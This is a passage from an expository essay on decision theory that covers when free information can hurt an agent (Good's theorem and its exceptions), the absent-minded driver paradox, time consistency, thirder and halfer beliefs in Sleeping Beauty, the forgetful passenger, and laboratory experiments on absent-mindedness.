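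It is misleading, though, to say that giving up knowledge makes the best sequence available to him. The driver with the secretive passenger gives up the same knowledge and still has no chance of getting home. And if the driver with two fair tosses could regain that knowledge before setting off, he should. He would lose nothing if it came too late to use, and he could expect to gain 1.25 if it came in time.

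## When free information can and cannot hurt

Learning how both coins would land was worth 1.25 to the driver if he learned it in time to use it, and did him no harm if he learned it too late. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and can often expect to do better. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had found versions of this result earlier. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct given their evidence. Good's three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, answered that the extra evidence helps us act.

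Good's proof relies on some things that a forgetful agent may not have. A different proof does cover forgetful agents, though it says less.

### Good's proof

Zollman's traveller illustrates the theorem. The quick itinerary is worth 1 if the first leg is on time and 0 if it is late, which has a probability of 0.2. Without further information, she books it and expects 0.8, since the slow itinerary would give her only 0.6. Now suppose the airline will tell her for free, before she books, whether the first leg will be late. She then books the quick itinerary if it will be on time and the slow one if it won't, and expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The value of the information is the difference, 0.12.

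A vaguer forecast might be worth nothing. Suppose the airline only issues warnings, and the chance of a delay on a day with a warning is 0.3. The quick itinerary is still worth 0.7 on such a day, so she books it with or without a warning and is no worse off for having read the forecast.

In general, let a* be the act with the highest expected utility before the agent observes anything, and call that expected utility M. The agent will make one of several observations, e₁ to eₙ, with probabilities P(e₁) to P(eₙ). Write V(a, e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has observed e. Before the observation, the expected utility of a* is the average of what it will be afterwards:

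P(e₁)V(a*, e₁) + … + P(eₙ)V(a*, eₙ) = M.

After observing e, the agent chooses the act with the highest V(a, e). This value is at least V(a*, e), because a* is one of the available acts. Replacing each V in the sum with this maximum therefore can't lower the total, so the agent who looks first expects at least M. The agent expects strictly more than M if some possible observation would make another act better than a*.

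### What the proof assumes

The agent has to update by *conditionalisation*, which means that after observing e, her new probability for any proposition is her old probability for it given e. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that she must also be certain in advance that she will update this way. Suppose the traveller suspects that any warning will frighten her into treating the delay as certain. On days with a warning, she would book the slow itinerary, worth 0.6, when the quick one is worth 0.7. On other days she would book the quick one, as she would have without the forecast. Reading the forecast can only make her choice worse, so she should refuse to read it. Neth argues that people have good reasons to be uncertain about their own updating, and that rationality can therefore require them to prefer ignorance.

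She must also expect to act on her new probabilities in the way that looks best to her now, and even an agent who updates perfectly can fail to meet this condition. Decision theorists call it dynamic consistency, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with identifying its role.

Getting the information must not change the problem either. In a game it can, because other players may react to what the agent knows. The acts also must not affect how likely the states are, since the proof uses the same probabilities to assess every act. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this dependence as a separate source of failure, which Teddy Seidenfeld isolated in 2009. The absent-minded driver's problem violates this condition if we treat his location as the state, because whether he is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first, as Piccione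 and Rubinstein remark.

According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that the theorem can also fail for agents whose probabilities are imprecise, and for agents with certain unusual probabilities over infinitely many possibilities.

Free information can hurt an agent who considers infinitely many possibilities. Suppose he is about to see the first of two hidden whole numbers and regards every whole number as equally likely for each. Ordinary probabilities don't allow this, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, not 1. He has to drop countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole. Suppose he can also choose between 0.3 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the first number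 is the larger. By symmetry he can give the bet a probability of 1/2, so he prefers it. But whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger. Once he sees it, he is certain that the second number is larger and takes the 0.3. He can foresee this, so by his own present estimate, looking lowers his expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.3. Good's proof breaks down at the averaging step, because the bet is worth 1/2 now and will be worth 0 after every possible observation.

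Imprecise probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair, and knows so little about some unrelated claim that she allows its probability to be anything from 0 to 1. She then learns whether the coin "matches" the claim, meaning that it landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. If they match, heads is as probable as the claim, so the probability of heads could also be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if they don't match. If she judges each option by the least favourable probability she allows, she will now turn down a bet on heads that she would gladly have taken before.

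The driver has neither problem, because his tree is finite and his probabilities are exact.

### A proof for forgetful agents

The driver's beliefs at an exit are controversial, so a proof that doesn't use them would be better. We can get one by treating information as a finer grouping of decision points. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) measures the value of information this way, comparing a decision problem with versions in which the agent can tell more of the points apart. Its results are for problems without absentmindedness, but the basic argument also works for the driver.

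Splitting any information set into two parts, A and B, so that the agent knows which part he is in, can't lower his best planned payoff. Any rule he could have followed before the split gave each act some probability at the old set, and he can use those same probabilities at both A and B. If he makes a fresh draw at each decision point, as before, every path through the tree keeps its probability, so the rule has the same planned payoff. All the old rules are therefore still available with their old payoffs, and the split only adds new ones.

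For example, a driver who can tell the exits apart can still continue with probability 2/3 at both, but he can also get home every time. The red and blue signs also split his information set, but they give him less information.

The same argument covers an unreliable clue. Suppose chance decides before the journey what the clue will read at each exit. If the driver never sees the clue, this extra chance move doesn't change his best planned payoff. Letting him see it splits his information set according to what it reads, and splitting can't lower that payoff.

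This proof needs fewer assumptions than Good's. It compares complete rules, each with its own probabilities of reaching each exit, so the driver's location can depend on what he does. He doesn't have to update by conditionalisation, because no step uses the beliefs he has while driving. But the proof still assumes that he follows the rule he chose and that the rest of the decision tree stays the same.

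### A clue too weak to obey

In the 2009 thread, SilasBarta thought he had found a case in which the driver should throw information away. He gave the driver a hint about his location that is right with probability r at each exit, and had him obey it, continuing if it reads "first" and leaving if it reads "second". The driver gets home if the hint is right both times, which has probability r². He reaches the motel if it is right at the first exit and wrong at the second, which has probability r(1 − r). His planned payoff is

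4r² + r(1 − r) = r(3r + 1),

which exceeds 4/3 only if r is above about 0.5205. Below that, SilasBarta concluded, the driver should ignore the hint and toss his best coin, so "throwing away information helps you".

Wei Dai pointed out that he had left out all the rules between obeying the hint and ignoring it. His own example used a slightly different clue. With probability k the clue is right at both exits. Otherwise it reads "first" at both or "second" at both, equally often. The driver continues with probability x if the clue reads "first" and y if it reads "second", for a planned payoff of

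k(4x − 3xy) + ½(1 − k)(4x − 3x²) + ½(1 − k)(4y − 3y²).

If he ignores the clue, he sets both x and y to 2/3 and earns 4/3. Now let him lean towards the clue a little, by raising x by a small amount d and lowering y by the same amount. On journeys where the clue reads the same at both exits, he is using a slightly wrong coin both times, which costs him 3d². On journeys where it is right at both exits, he gains 4d + 3d². His planned payoff therefore changes by

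k(4d + 3d²) − 3(1 − k)d² = 4kd − 3(1 − 2k)d².

If d is small enough, d² is tiny compared with d and the change is positive, however small k is. So the driver can always profit from the clue, but he should lean on it only as much as it deserves. The best d is 2k/(3(1 − 2k)), which adds 4k²/(3(1 − 2k)) to his planned payoff. (This is the best rule of any kind until k reaches 1/4, where x reaches 1. Above that he should always continue on "first", and y keeps falling until it reaches 0 at k = 2/5.)

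Wei Dai's first calculation used k = 0.02, which makes the clue right 51% of the time at each exit. The best rule then earns 1.33389, a gain of about 0.0006. When he tried k = 0.2, the best rule earned 1.42. Always obeying that clue would earn only 1.2, because the driver would get home with probability 0.2, reach the motel with probability 0.4 and end up in the disastrous area with probability 0.4.

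For any k, obeying the clue earns 4k + ½(1 − k), or (1 + 7k)/2. This is more than 4/3 only if k is greater than 5/21, or about 0.238.

| k | x, on "first" | y, on "second" | Best planned payoff | If he simply obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.3333 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.681 | 0.653 | 1.3339 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 5/21 | 0.970 | 0.364 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
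| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When k is exactly 5/21, using the clue properly raises the driver's planned payoff from 4/3 to 1.48. If he considered only obeying it or ignoring it, he would think it worthless, because both earn 4/3.

Obeying a weak clue is a bad idea because the clue is usually the same at both exits. The driver then does the same thing twice and loses the variation he would get from tossing a coin at each exit. At k = 0, obeying the clue is equivalent to tossing a coin once in the bar and following the result at both exits.

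SilasBarta accepted the correction but disputed the figure of 1.2. When k is 0.2, the clue is right 60% of the time at each exit, and for that accuracy his formula gives 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68. He and Wei Dai each had the right answer for their own clue, because SilasBarta's clue makes its mistakes independently at the two exits and Wei Dai's doesn't. As another commenter explained, a driver who reads "first" at the first exit in Wei Dai's example will read "first" again at the second exit two times out of three.

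Independent mistakes are better for the driver, since they let the readings differ within a journey. Even at r = 1/2, where SilasBarta's hint carries no information, it works as a fair coin, and obeying it earns 1.25. The driver can earn the full 4/3 by always continuing on "first" and continuing one time in three on "second". This rule relies heavily on the hint without lowering his payoff, so his payoff rises quickly once the hint becomes slightly informative. At r = 0.51, SilasBarta found that the best rule earns 1.361, and this gain over 4/3 is nearly fifty times what Wei Dai's clue provides at the same accuracy.

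### Learning something and then forgetting it

The splitting argument covers only the best rule an agent can choose in advance, not whether he will keep to it. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, he may not. This is the original version of the match-nature game, where an agent who doesn't stop for a payoff of 2 has to name a side after forgetting which one chance chose. Halpern and Pass give the game lopsided payoffs. If chance chose left, naming left gives 3 and naming right gives −6. If chance chose right, naming right gives 4 and naming left gives −2.

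The agent's best plan is to stop after "left", and to go on after "right" and then name right. This gives him 2 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 3. The reverse plan, going on only after "left", averages 2.5.

If he couldn't see chance's move at all, he would do best to stop, for a payoff of 2. Going on would average 0.5 if he named left and −1 if he named right. Seeing the move is therefore worth 1 to him, even though he will forget it.

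If he sees chance move left, his plan is to stop and take 2, but he notices he could get 3 by going on and naming left. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan *time consistent* if the agent never reaches an information set where some other plan for the remainder has a higher expected payoff. His best plan is not time consistent, because another plan looks better after chance moves left.

If he gives in and continues, he forgets what he saw. When he has to name a side, he can rely only on the plan he made at the start, which he either remembers or works out again. Under that plan he continues only after "right", so he names right and gets −6.

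| What the agent does | After "left" | After "right" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see chance's move, and stops | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sees it and keeps to the best plan | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sees it, goes on either way, then names right | −6 | 4 | −1 |
| Sees it, goes on either way and remembers it | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

An agent who gives in to the temptation averages −1, which is 3 less than if he had never seen chance's move. If he knows in advance that he will give in, he should refuse to look, even though looking is free and nobody else is involved. He could look and then ignore the information, but that doesn't help him if he knows he won't. He is therefore an exception to the common textbook claim that information can hurt only in games with other players, since a lone decision maker can ignore it.

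The harm comes from what he does after seeing "left". An agent who sees the same thing and keeps to his plan averages 3. If he refuses to look, he avoids the temptation to abandon his plan but also loses the benefit of the information, so he ends up with 2. He would do better to look and have somebody hold him to his plan.

Given what he knows after "left", whether going on is the right choice depends on what he will do later. Let s be the probability that he will name left if he goes on. Going on is then worth 3s − 6(1 − s) = 9s − 6, which is more than 2 only if s is greater than 8/9. One could blame the information because it makes going on the right choice, but that requires him to be almost sure that he will still name left after forgetting why he changed his mind.

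Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, argues that the agent has no grounds for believing this. An agent who notices no departure from her plan will assume there wasn't one, and this agent can't notice a departure because she has forgotten which way chance moved. Battigalli compares the forgetful agent to two teammates. Player I sees chance's move and decides whether to go on, and Player II names the side. Player I can't tell Player II that the result was "left". If Player I goes on, Player II will infer that the result was "right", because the plan was to go on only after "right".

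Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker test, *constrained time consistency*. An agent who reconsiders her plan at some point has to assume that she will follow the original plan at every later information set she could reach under it. In Example 2 this means comparing 2 with −6, so she is no longer tempted. He proves that every best plan passes. But some inferior plans pass too, including the reverse plan that averages 2.5. Under that plan the agent expects to name left whenever she goes on, so she has no reason to go on after "right" and get −2. An agent therefore can't use the test to choose her initial plan.

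The agent may also remember changing his mind. Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, follow Halpern's earlier observation that an agent who always knows his current strategy can then work out what chance did. If he is still using the original plan when he has to name a side, chance must have moved right, and if he has switched, it must have moved left. He therefore always names the correct side and averages 3.5. Switching was a good idea in this case, and seeing chance's move is worth 1.5 to him. But he is no longer the agent in the tree, because knowing his own decision restores the memory he was supposed to have lost and lets him tell apart two points that were supposed to look the same.

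Piccione and Rubinstein write that a complete model should specify how far the agent can use what he knows, before he forgets it, to influence what he does afterwards, and they recognise that the example leaves this open. They also admit that their test of time consistency assumes he can commit to a new course of action, and that this assumption is naive if he knows he may change course again. Halpern and Pass consider a version of the problem in which the agent commits to a strategy at the start, and in that version they rule out any switch that would make him act differently at two points in the same information set.

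An agent with imperfect recall doesn't always face such a temptation. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plans are exactly the time-consistent ones if the agent isn't absent-minded and his forgetting is of a limited kind, which Battigalli describes as forgetting one's own choices but never what one knew about chance. The proof uses splitting. Suppose such an agent reaches a point where some new plan for the remainder looks better than his best plan. If every later information set were split according to whether he has passed this point, he could safely use the new plan if he has and the old one if he hasn't. In Example 2, the agent would need this split to name the correct side. But an agent who has forgotten only his own choices doesn't need it. If he follows a pure rule, he can work out from the rule what he chose, and therefore whether he has passed the point. He could then have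 included the new plan in his original one, so the original wasn't the best.

The theorem doesn't cover absent-minded agents, so the driver may also be tempted to deviate from his plan, even though he learns nothing about chance events while driving.

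## Why reaching an exit seems to give a reason to change the plan

In Example 2, seeing which way chance moved tempts the agent to abandon his plan. The absent-minded driver sees only an exit, and he was already certain in the bar that he would reach one. He still seems to have a reason to change his plan when he reaches it.

Piccione and Rubinstein start with a driver who cannot randomize. In the bar he decides always to continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he remembers this rule and infers that he passes both exits on every journey, so he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each one. Continuing from either exit takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Leaving takes him home (payoff 4) from the second exit and into the disastrous area (payoff 0) from the first, so its expected payoff is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2, and apparently he should leave.

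But a driver who leaves whenever he reaches an exit never gets past the first one. So if he is going to leave, he must be at the first exit, where leaving is worth 0 and he should continue. If he is going to continue, he has a probability of 1/2 of being at each exit, which again gives him a reason to leave. His rule is his only evidence about where he is, so when he reconsiders the rule he has to reconsider the evidence too.

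Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles that normally agree. Under the first, an agent who has chosen the best plan doesn't need to check it again when carrying it out, unless his information or preferences have changed. Under the second, an agent should always do whatever has the highest expected payoff given what he believes at that moment. Economists know many cases in which people abandon a good plan, usually because their tastes have changed or they have learned something about a chance event. But the driver wants the same things at the exit as he did in the bar, and he already knew that he would reach an exit.

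The figure of 2 is suspicious, though. Suppose he makes 100 journeys and always continues. He visits each exit 100 times. Leaving on all 200 visits would seem to earn him 0 on each visit to the first exit and 4 on each visit to the second, an average of 2. But if he left on every visit, he would never reach the second exit. He could average 2 per journey only if something picked one of the two exits at random on each journey and made him leave at that one alone.

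An agent who can toss a coin may face the same temptation. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, such an agent still does best with a pure rule. He turns left or right at a junction, and if he turns left he comes to a second junction that looks the same. Either turn there leads to a third, which he recognises. Turning left all three times is worth 1, turning left once and then right twice is worth 3, and every other route is worth 0. His best rule is to turn left everywhere. But when he reaches one of the two junctions that look alike, he gives each a probability of 1/2, and turning right from now on looks worth 1.5.

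### The driver reconsiders his coin

A driver with a coin plans to continue with probability 2/3. If he makes 900 journeys on this rule, he reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. Of his 1,500 visits, 3/5 are to the first exit, so on reaching an exit he gives a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. In general he makes p visits to the second exit, on average, for each visit to the first, which makes his location belief

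α = 1/(1 + p).

Piccione and Rubinstein call a belief *consistent* with a rule if it matches these long-run proportions.

Now he works out what the rule is worth from where he is. If he is at the first exit, the whole journey is still ahead of him and the rule is worth its planned payoff, 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 4 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p, which comes to 4 − 3p. He doesn't know which exit he is at, so he weights the two by his belief:

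α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With p = 2/3 and α = 3/5, this is 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6. In the bar, the same rule was worth only 4/3 to him. Grove and Halpern's 1997 reply is about this rise. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as saying that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for calling off the game while in the bar, but would refuse the same offer at an exit.

He can also find a rule that looks even better. The rule he finds depends on what he assumes about α when he imagines using a different p, and there are three answers in the literature.

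Piccione and Rubinstein first keep α fixed. This is reasonable if the driver thinks that nothing he decides now can affect whether he has already passed an exit. The expression is then highest at

p = (7α − 3)/(6α),

or at p = 0 if this is negative. With α = 3/5 it gives p = 1/3, which looks worth 1.8 against 1.6 for the original rule. The formula gives 2/3 only if α = 1, so he is content with his plan only if he is sure that he hasn't passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable.

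But if he follows the rule p = 1/3, he should no longer believe that α is 3/5. He now gets past the first exit on only a third of his journeys, so α is 3/4, and the formula gives p = 1/2. That lowers α to 2/3, and the best p becomes 5/12. If he keeps correcting himself this way, p converges to 4/9, where α is 9/13 and the formula gives 4/9 again. Substituting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula gives the same answer directly, since it becomes p = (4 − 3p)/6.

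The rule p = 4/9 is the only time-consistent one in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, which means that the driver has no wish to change it when he reaches an exit and holds the belief that goes with it. Their reply to the critics turns this into a test. At each exit, a computer program works out the rational rule and prompts the driver to type Y to carry it out or N to replace it with some other fixed probability of continuing. One would expect a rational driver to type Y whatever the alternative is. If he maximises his expected payoff at the exit, only p = 4/9 guarantees that he will. Piccione and Rubinstein don't recommend the rule on these grounds, and add that it is easy to find a test that it fails. For example, it does badly when judged by its planned payoff, which is 32/27, or about 1.19, well below 4/3.

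The third answer comes from letting α change as the driver considers different values of p. Schwarz thinks Piccione and Rubinstein overlooked this when they kept α fixed. If the driver has to use the same p at every exit, then choosing a low p now is evidence that he had a low p earlier, and therefore that he hasn't got past the first exit. Schwarz reports that Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, considers this version in an appendix. Putting α = 1/(1 + p) into the value before looking for the best p gives

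(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is about 1.67.

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, recommend the same rule and derive it by ordinary updating. They divide the evening into two periods and combine each period with each of the three destinations, which makes six possibilities. Before the driver looks around, each destination has its usual probability, split equally between the two periods. When he sees an exit, he can rule out the possibility that it is the second period and he is already on the road into the disastrous area, having left at the first exit. Conditionalising on this gives α = 1/(1 + p) and the value above. On their account the driver learns something at an exit, so it is unsurprising that his best rule changes. This depends on treating him as already unsure what time it is while he is still in the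 bar, which is strange.

| How he treats α | p | α | Value at an exit | Planned payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | 2/3 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Holds α at 3/5 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Makes belief and rule agree | 4/9 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| Lets α move with p | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 1.28 |

At an exit, all three revisions look better than the plan, but they earn less over whole journeys. A driver who always revised to 1/3 would average 1, which he could also get without randomizing.

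### Counting one journey twice

If the driver keeps to p = 2/3 on all 900 journeys, he ends up in the disastrous area 300 times, at home 200 times and at the motel 400 times. His payoffs add up to 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 per journey.

At an exit he averages over visits instead. Each of the 300 journeys into the disastrous area includes one visit to an exit, and every other journey includes two. He therefore counts the disastrous area 300 times, home 400 times and the motel 800 times. The total payoff is now 2,400, which divided by 1,500 visits gives 1.6. The good outcomes get double weight because he reaches two exits on the way to them, although he gets home only once.

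With α fixed at 3/5, he makes a further mistake when he assesses a new rule. He imagines using p = 1/3 on all 900 visits to the first exit and all 600 visits to the second. From the first exit he would get home 200 times and to the motel 100 times, and from the second he would get home 400 times and to the motel 200 times. The payoffs add up to 2,700, and dividing by the 1,500 visits gives 1.8. But he made 600 visits to the second exit only because he had used the old rule at the first. With the new rule he would make 300, so his calculation includes payoffs from journeys that the new rule would have ended at the first exit.

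Letting α vary with p corrects this mistake, since the number of visits to the second exit now depends on the new rule, but it doesn't correct the weighting. A journey that ends in the disastrous area pays 0, and any other journey includes visits to both exits, so adding up the final payoff over all visits always gives 8p − 6p², exactly twice the planned payoff. Dividing by the average number of visits per journey, 1 + p, gives Rabinowicz's expression. When the driver lowers p from 2/3 to 0.53, his total payoff over 900 journeys falls from 1,200 to about 1,148, but his average payoff per visit rises because he makes only about 1,375 visits instead of 1,500.

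He has no reason to want a high average per visit. Even if somebody paid him his final payoff twice on journeys with two visits, he would still do best with p = 2/3, because the extra payment would double his planned payoff whatever p he chose. The average per visit is highest at p = 0.53 only because the planned payoff is divided by 1 + p.

The belief 1/(1 + p) is still correct as the fraction of his visits that are to the first exit. His mistake is using it to weight payoffs that he receives once per journey.

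### Thirders and halfers

There is another way to form α. Piccione and Rubinstein call it Z-consistency. The driver starts with the probability of each complete journey and divides it equally among the exits on that journey. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, and all of this goes to the first exit. Otherwise he visits both exits, and each gets half of the remaining p. His belief is then

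α = 1 − p + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

| p | α by visits, 1/(1 + p) | α by journeys, 1 − p/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two methods agree only for the pure rules, which are always to exit or always to continue. If the driver randomizes, counting by journeys makes him more confident that he is at the first exit than the other method does.

The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is? *Thirders*, such as Adam Elga, answer 1/3, because the three possible wakings are equally likely. *Halfers*, such as David Lewis, answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has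 learned nothing about how it landed.

Schwarz explains the connection using a driver who tosses a fair coin at an exit and continues if it lands tails. When the driver is at an exit, there are three possibilities: he is at the first and the coin will land heads, he is at the first and the coin will land tails, or he is at the second, having already tossed tails. A thirder counts by visits and gives each possibility a probability of 1/3, so α is 2/3. A halfer counts by journeys and gives 1/2 to the first possibility and 1/4 to each of the others, so α is 3/4.

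Becoming a halfer doesn't automatically cure the driver of his wish to revise. With p = 2/3 his α is now 2/3, and if he puts this into Piccione and Rubinstein's formula he finds that the best p is 5/12. They remark that the paradox survives either way of forming beliefs. Schwarz's answer is that one has to be a halfer throughout. The formula treats a driver who is at the first exit as having a chance p of getting past it, and a halfer can't accept this. With p = 2/3, he gives 1/3 to being at the first exit and about to leave, 1/3 to being there and about to continue, and 1/3 to being at the second exit. If a passer-by told him that this was the first exit, he would have to give his next toss an even chance of coming up "continue", although he knows that the coin is weighted two to one in favour of it. If he accepts this consequence, the rule's value at an exit is 4p − 3p² again, the same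 as in the bar. (Other ways of restoring 2/3 leave the belief alone and change what the driver takes himself to be choosing.)

The halfer can also lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 5 has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, and Milano and Perea call it an early formulation of the problem. Chance moves left or right with equal probability. After "left", the agent reaches his information set once. After "right", he reaches it twice if his rule is to continue. A halfer therefore gives 1/2 to "left" whenever he is there. At every visit, somebody offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if chance moved left and loses him $1 if it moved right. He expects to gain 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $1 = 5 cents, so he accepts. But if chance moved right, he accepts twice and loses $2, so on average he loses 45 cents each time he plays. A thirder gives "left" only 1/3, so he expects to lose 30 cents on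 each bet and turns it down.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as "a sort of" money pump. The agent doesn't lose every time he plays, since he gains $1.10 if chance moved left. Milano and Perea show how to make him lose for certain, using two bets on whether the driver reaches a "safe harbour", meaning home or the motel. A bookmaker offers him one bet before he sets off and the other at every exit.

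For example, take a driver who continues with probability 2/3. In the bar he gives probability 2/3 to reaching a safe harbour, and if he is a halfer he still does so at an exit. The first bet pays him 15 if he reaches a safe harbour and costs him 22 if he doesn't, so he expects to gain about 2.7. The second costs him 10 if he reaches a safe harbour and pays him 21 if he doesn't, so he expects to gain about 0.3. He accepts each bet whenever he can. If he leaves at the first exit, he loses 22 and wins 21, for a net loss of 1. If he gets past it, he wins 15 but loses 20 because he has taken the second bet twice, for a net loss of 5.

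Milano and Perea prove that bets of this form can't guarantee a loss if and only if the driver's probability of a safe harbour at an exit is 2p/(1 + p), which is the thirder's value. When p = 2/3, this probability is 4/5, and a driver who believes it turns down the second bet.

They offer the theorem in support of continuing with probability 0.53, but it only restricts what the driver may believe at an exit once his rule is given, and it holds for any rule strictly between the pure ones. A driver who keeps to p = 2/3 and assigns probability 4/5 to a safe harbour is just as safe from the bookmaker as one who continues with probability 0.53. Getting from the belief to the rule requires the further assumption that he maximises the average payoff per visit. Thirding suits the bets because they pay out once per visit, but getting home does not pay out that way.

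The betting argument against halfers also has a gap, because it assumes that the driver assesses each bet as if it were the only one. Milano and Perea defend this assumption by arguing that he has no immediate control over whether he bets at the other exit. But a halfer who knows that he accepts such bets also knows that he will have accepted two of them if he gets past the first exit. If he counts both stakes, he can see that the policy of accepting loses money and can refuse the bets without changing his beliefs.

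The dispute remains open. In *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, Baratgin and Walliser analyse the driver and Beauty in a common framework and find that the driver supports Elga's answer, while Schwarz draws the opposite lesson from him. In the later *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz finds that the belief alone doesn't settle what to do. Thirding and halfing each lead to different solutions depending on whether the driver treats his present choice as evidence of his choice at the other exit or considers only what it causes. According to Milano and Perea, thirding and treating the choice as evidence gives their 0.53.

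### A passenger with nothing to decide

The driver's beliefs and choices depend on each other so closely that it is hard to say which causes the trouble. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) separates them by removing the choice. A passenger sits in a car she can't control. At each of two intersections, the car exits with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues. Like the driver, she can't tell the intersections apart or remember whether she has passed one.

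At the start, she gives a probability of 1/4 to reaching the end of the road. At an intersection, she gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first, where the chance of reaching the end is 1/4, and 1/3 to being at the second, where it is 1/2. Her probability of reaching the end is now 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, up from 1/4, although she has no plan to reconsider and was certain all along that she would come to an intersection.

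The change affects what she should buy. Suppose somebody offers her a $30 lottery ticket at the start and at each intersection, and each ticket pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the road. At the start a ticket is worth $25 to her, so she would expect to lose $5 by buying it. At an intersection it is worth $33.33, so she buys it and expects to gain $3.33. But if she knows that she will reach an intersection and buy a ticket there, why not buy one at the start?

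Her answer is that she would be buying different tickets. If she buys at every intersection, she ends up with one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time, and two winning tickets a quarter of the time. On average she gains

1/2 × (−$30) + 1/4 × (−$60) + 1/4 × ($200 − $60) = $5

per journey. A ticket bought at the first intersection is as bad as one bought at the start, and loses $5 on average. A ticket bought at the second gains $20 on average, and she gets that far half the time. She would like to buy only at the second, but since she can't tell which one she is at, she does best to buy at both. She can work all this out before the car sets off and plan to refuse the first ticket and accept the rest. Aumann and colleagues conclude that there is nothing inconsistent about her behaviour.

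A halfer in the driver's position would still assign probability 1/4 to reaching the end of the road. If she assessed each ticket separately, she would refuse them all and miss an average gain of $5.

The shift doesn't require absentmindedness either. Aumann and colleagues give a second example with ordinary forgetting, in which the probability of an outcome is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2. These numbers can arise from three equally likely journeys. A passenger passes a red sign on the first, a blue sign on the second, and a red sign followed by a blue one on the third, where she has forgotten the red sign by the time she sees the blue. Whichever colour she sees, she could be on the third journey or one other, and the two are equally likely. The probability of the third journey rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because it gives her two occasions to ask where she is.

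The passenger's probabilities change for the same reason as the driver's, but the change does her no harm. When she buys two tickets and the car reaches the end of the road, she collects two prizes, so she is right to count that journey twice. The driver who abandons p = 2/3 also counts the journey twice, even though he collects its prize only once.

### What people do at the exit

Under all the revised rules, the driver exits more often than he planned. Experimenters have looked for the same tendency in people, but this is difficult because they have to keep participants from remembering whether they have already faced the decision.

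Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, thought that standard methods couldn't do this. They tested the economist Itzhak Gilboa's version of the problem, which replaces the driver with two agents who want the same outcome. One decides at the first exit and the other at the second, but neither knows which exit is theirs. According to Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, people who kept getting new partners came close to the probabilities that are best for the driver planning in the bar. People who kept the same partner learned to split the roles, with one always leaving and the other always continuing. With the driver's payoffs, this earns each pair an average of 2, which the driver can't match because he can't give himself a different role at each exit.

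The experiment has no planning stage, so it can't show whether anyone changes a plan. Deck and Sarangi also object that a second person brings in other motives. Somebody might continue, for example, because she wants her partner to get a turn.

They tried to make individuals forget. Their 54 students looked at road maps on a handheld device, some of them in a busy student union, for 30 periods of five seconds. In each period they chose whether to leave or continue, and also matched a letter for ten cents. Each of the 15 maps came up twice, and the choices applied to its first and second exits in that order. The method seems to have worked, because in a memory test afterwards the students gave the right answer for an average of 7.5 maps out of 14, where guessing would give 7. Finally, they planned a route for some of the maps without time pressure, making one choice that applied to both exits.

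On a map with payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, each 1 more than the driver's, 65% of the students took the first exit. 54% of the students had planned to continue but left at the first exit when they looked at the map for five seconds. On another map, with payoffs of 2, 5 and 3, the figure was 57%.

A third map makes these results harder to interpret. With payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, the two exits are worth 3.5 on average and the end of the road is worth 4, so a driver who plans to continue has no reason to change his mind even if he gives each exit a probability of 1/2. Yet 64% of the students took the first exit on this map too. Deck and Sarangi call this behaviour perplexing. The result suggests that many students were simply hoping to hit the 5. The comparison with their plans is also uneven, because a plan had to be a pure rule, while at the exits they could choose differently each time.

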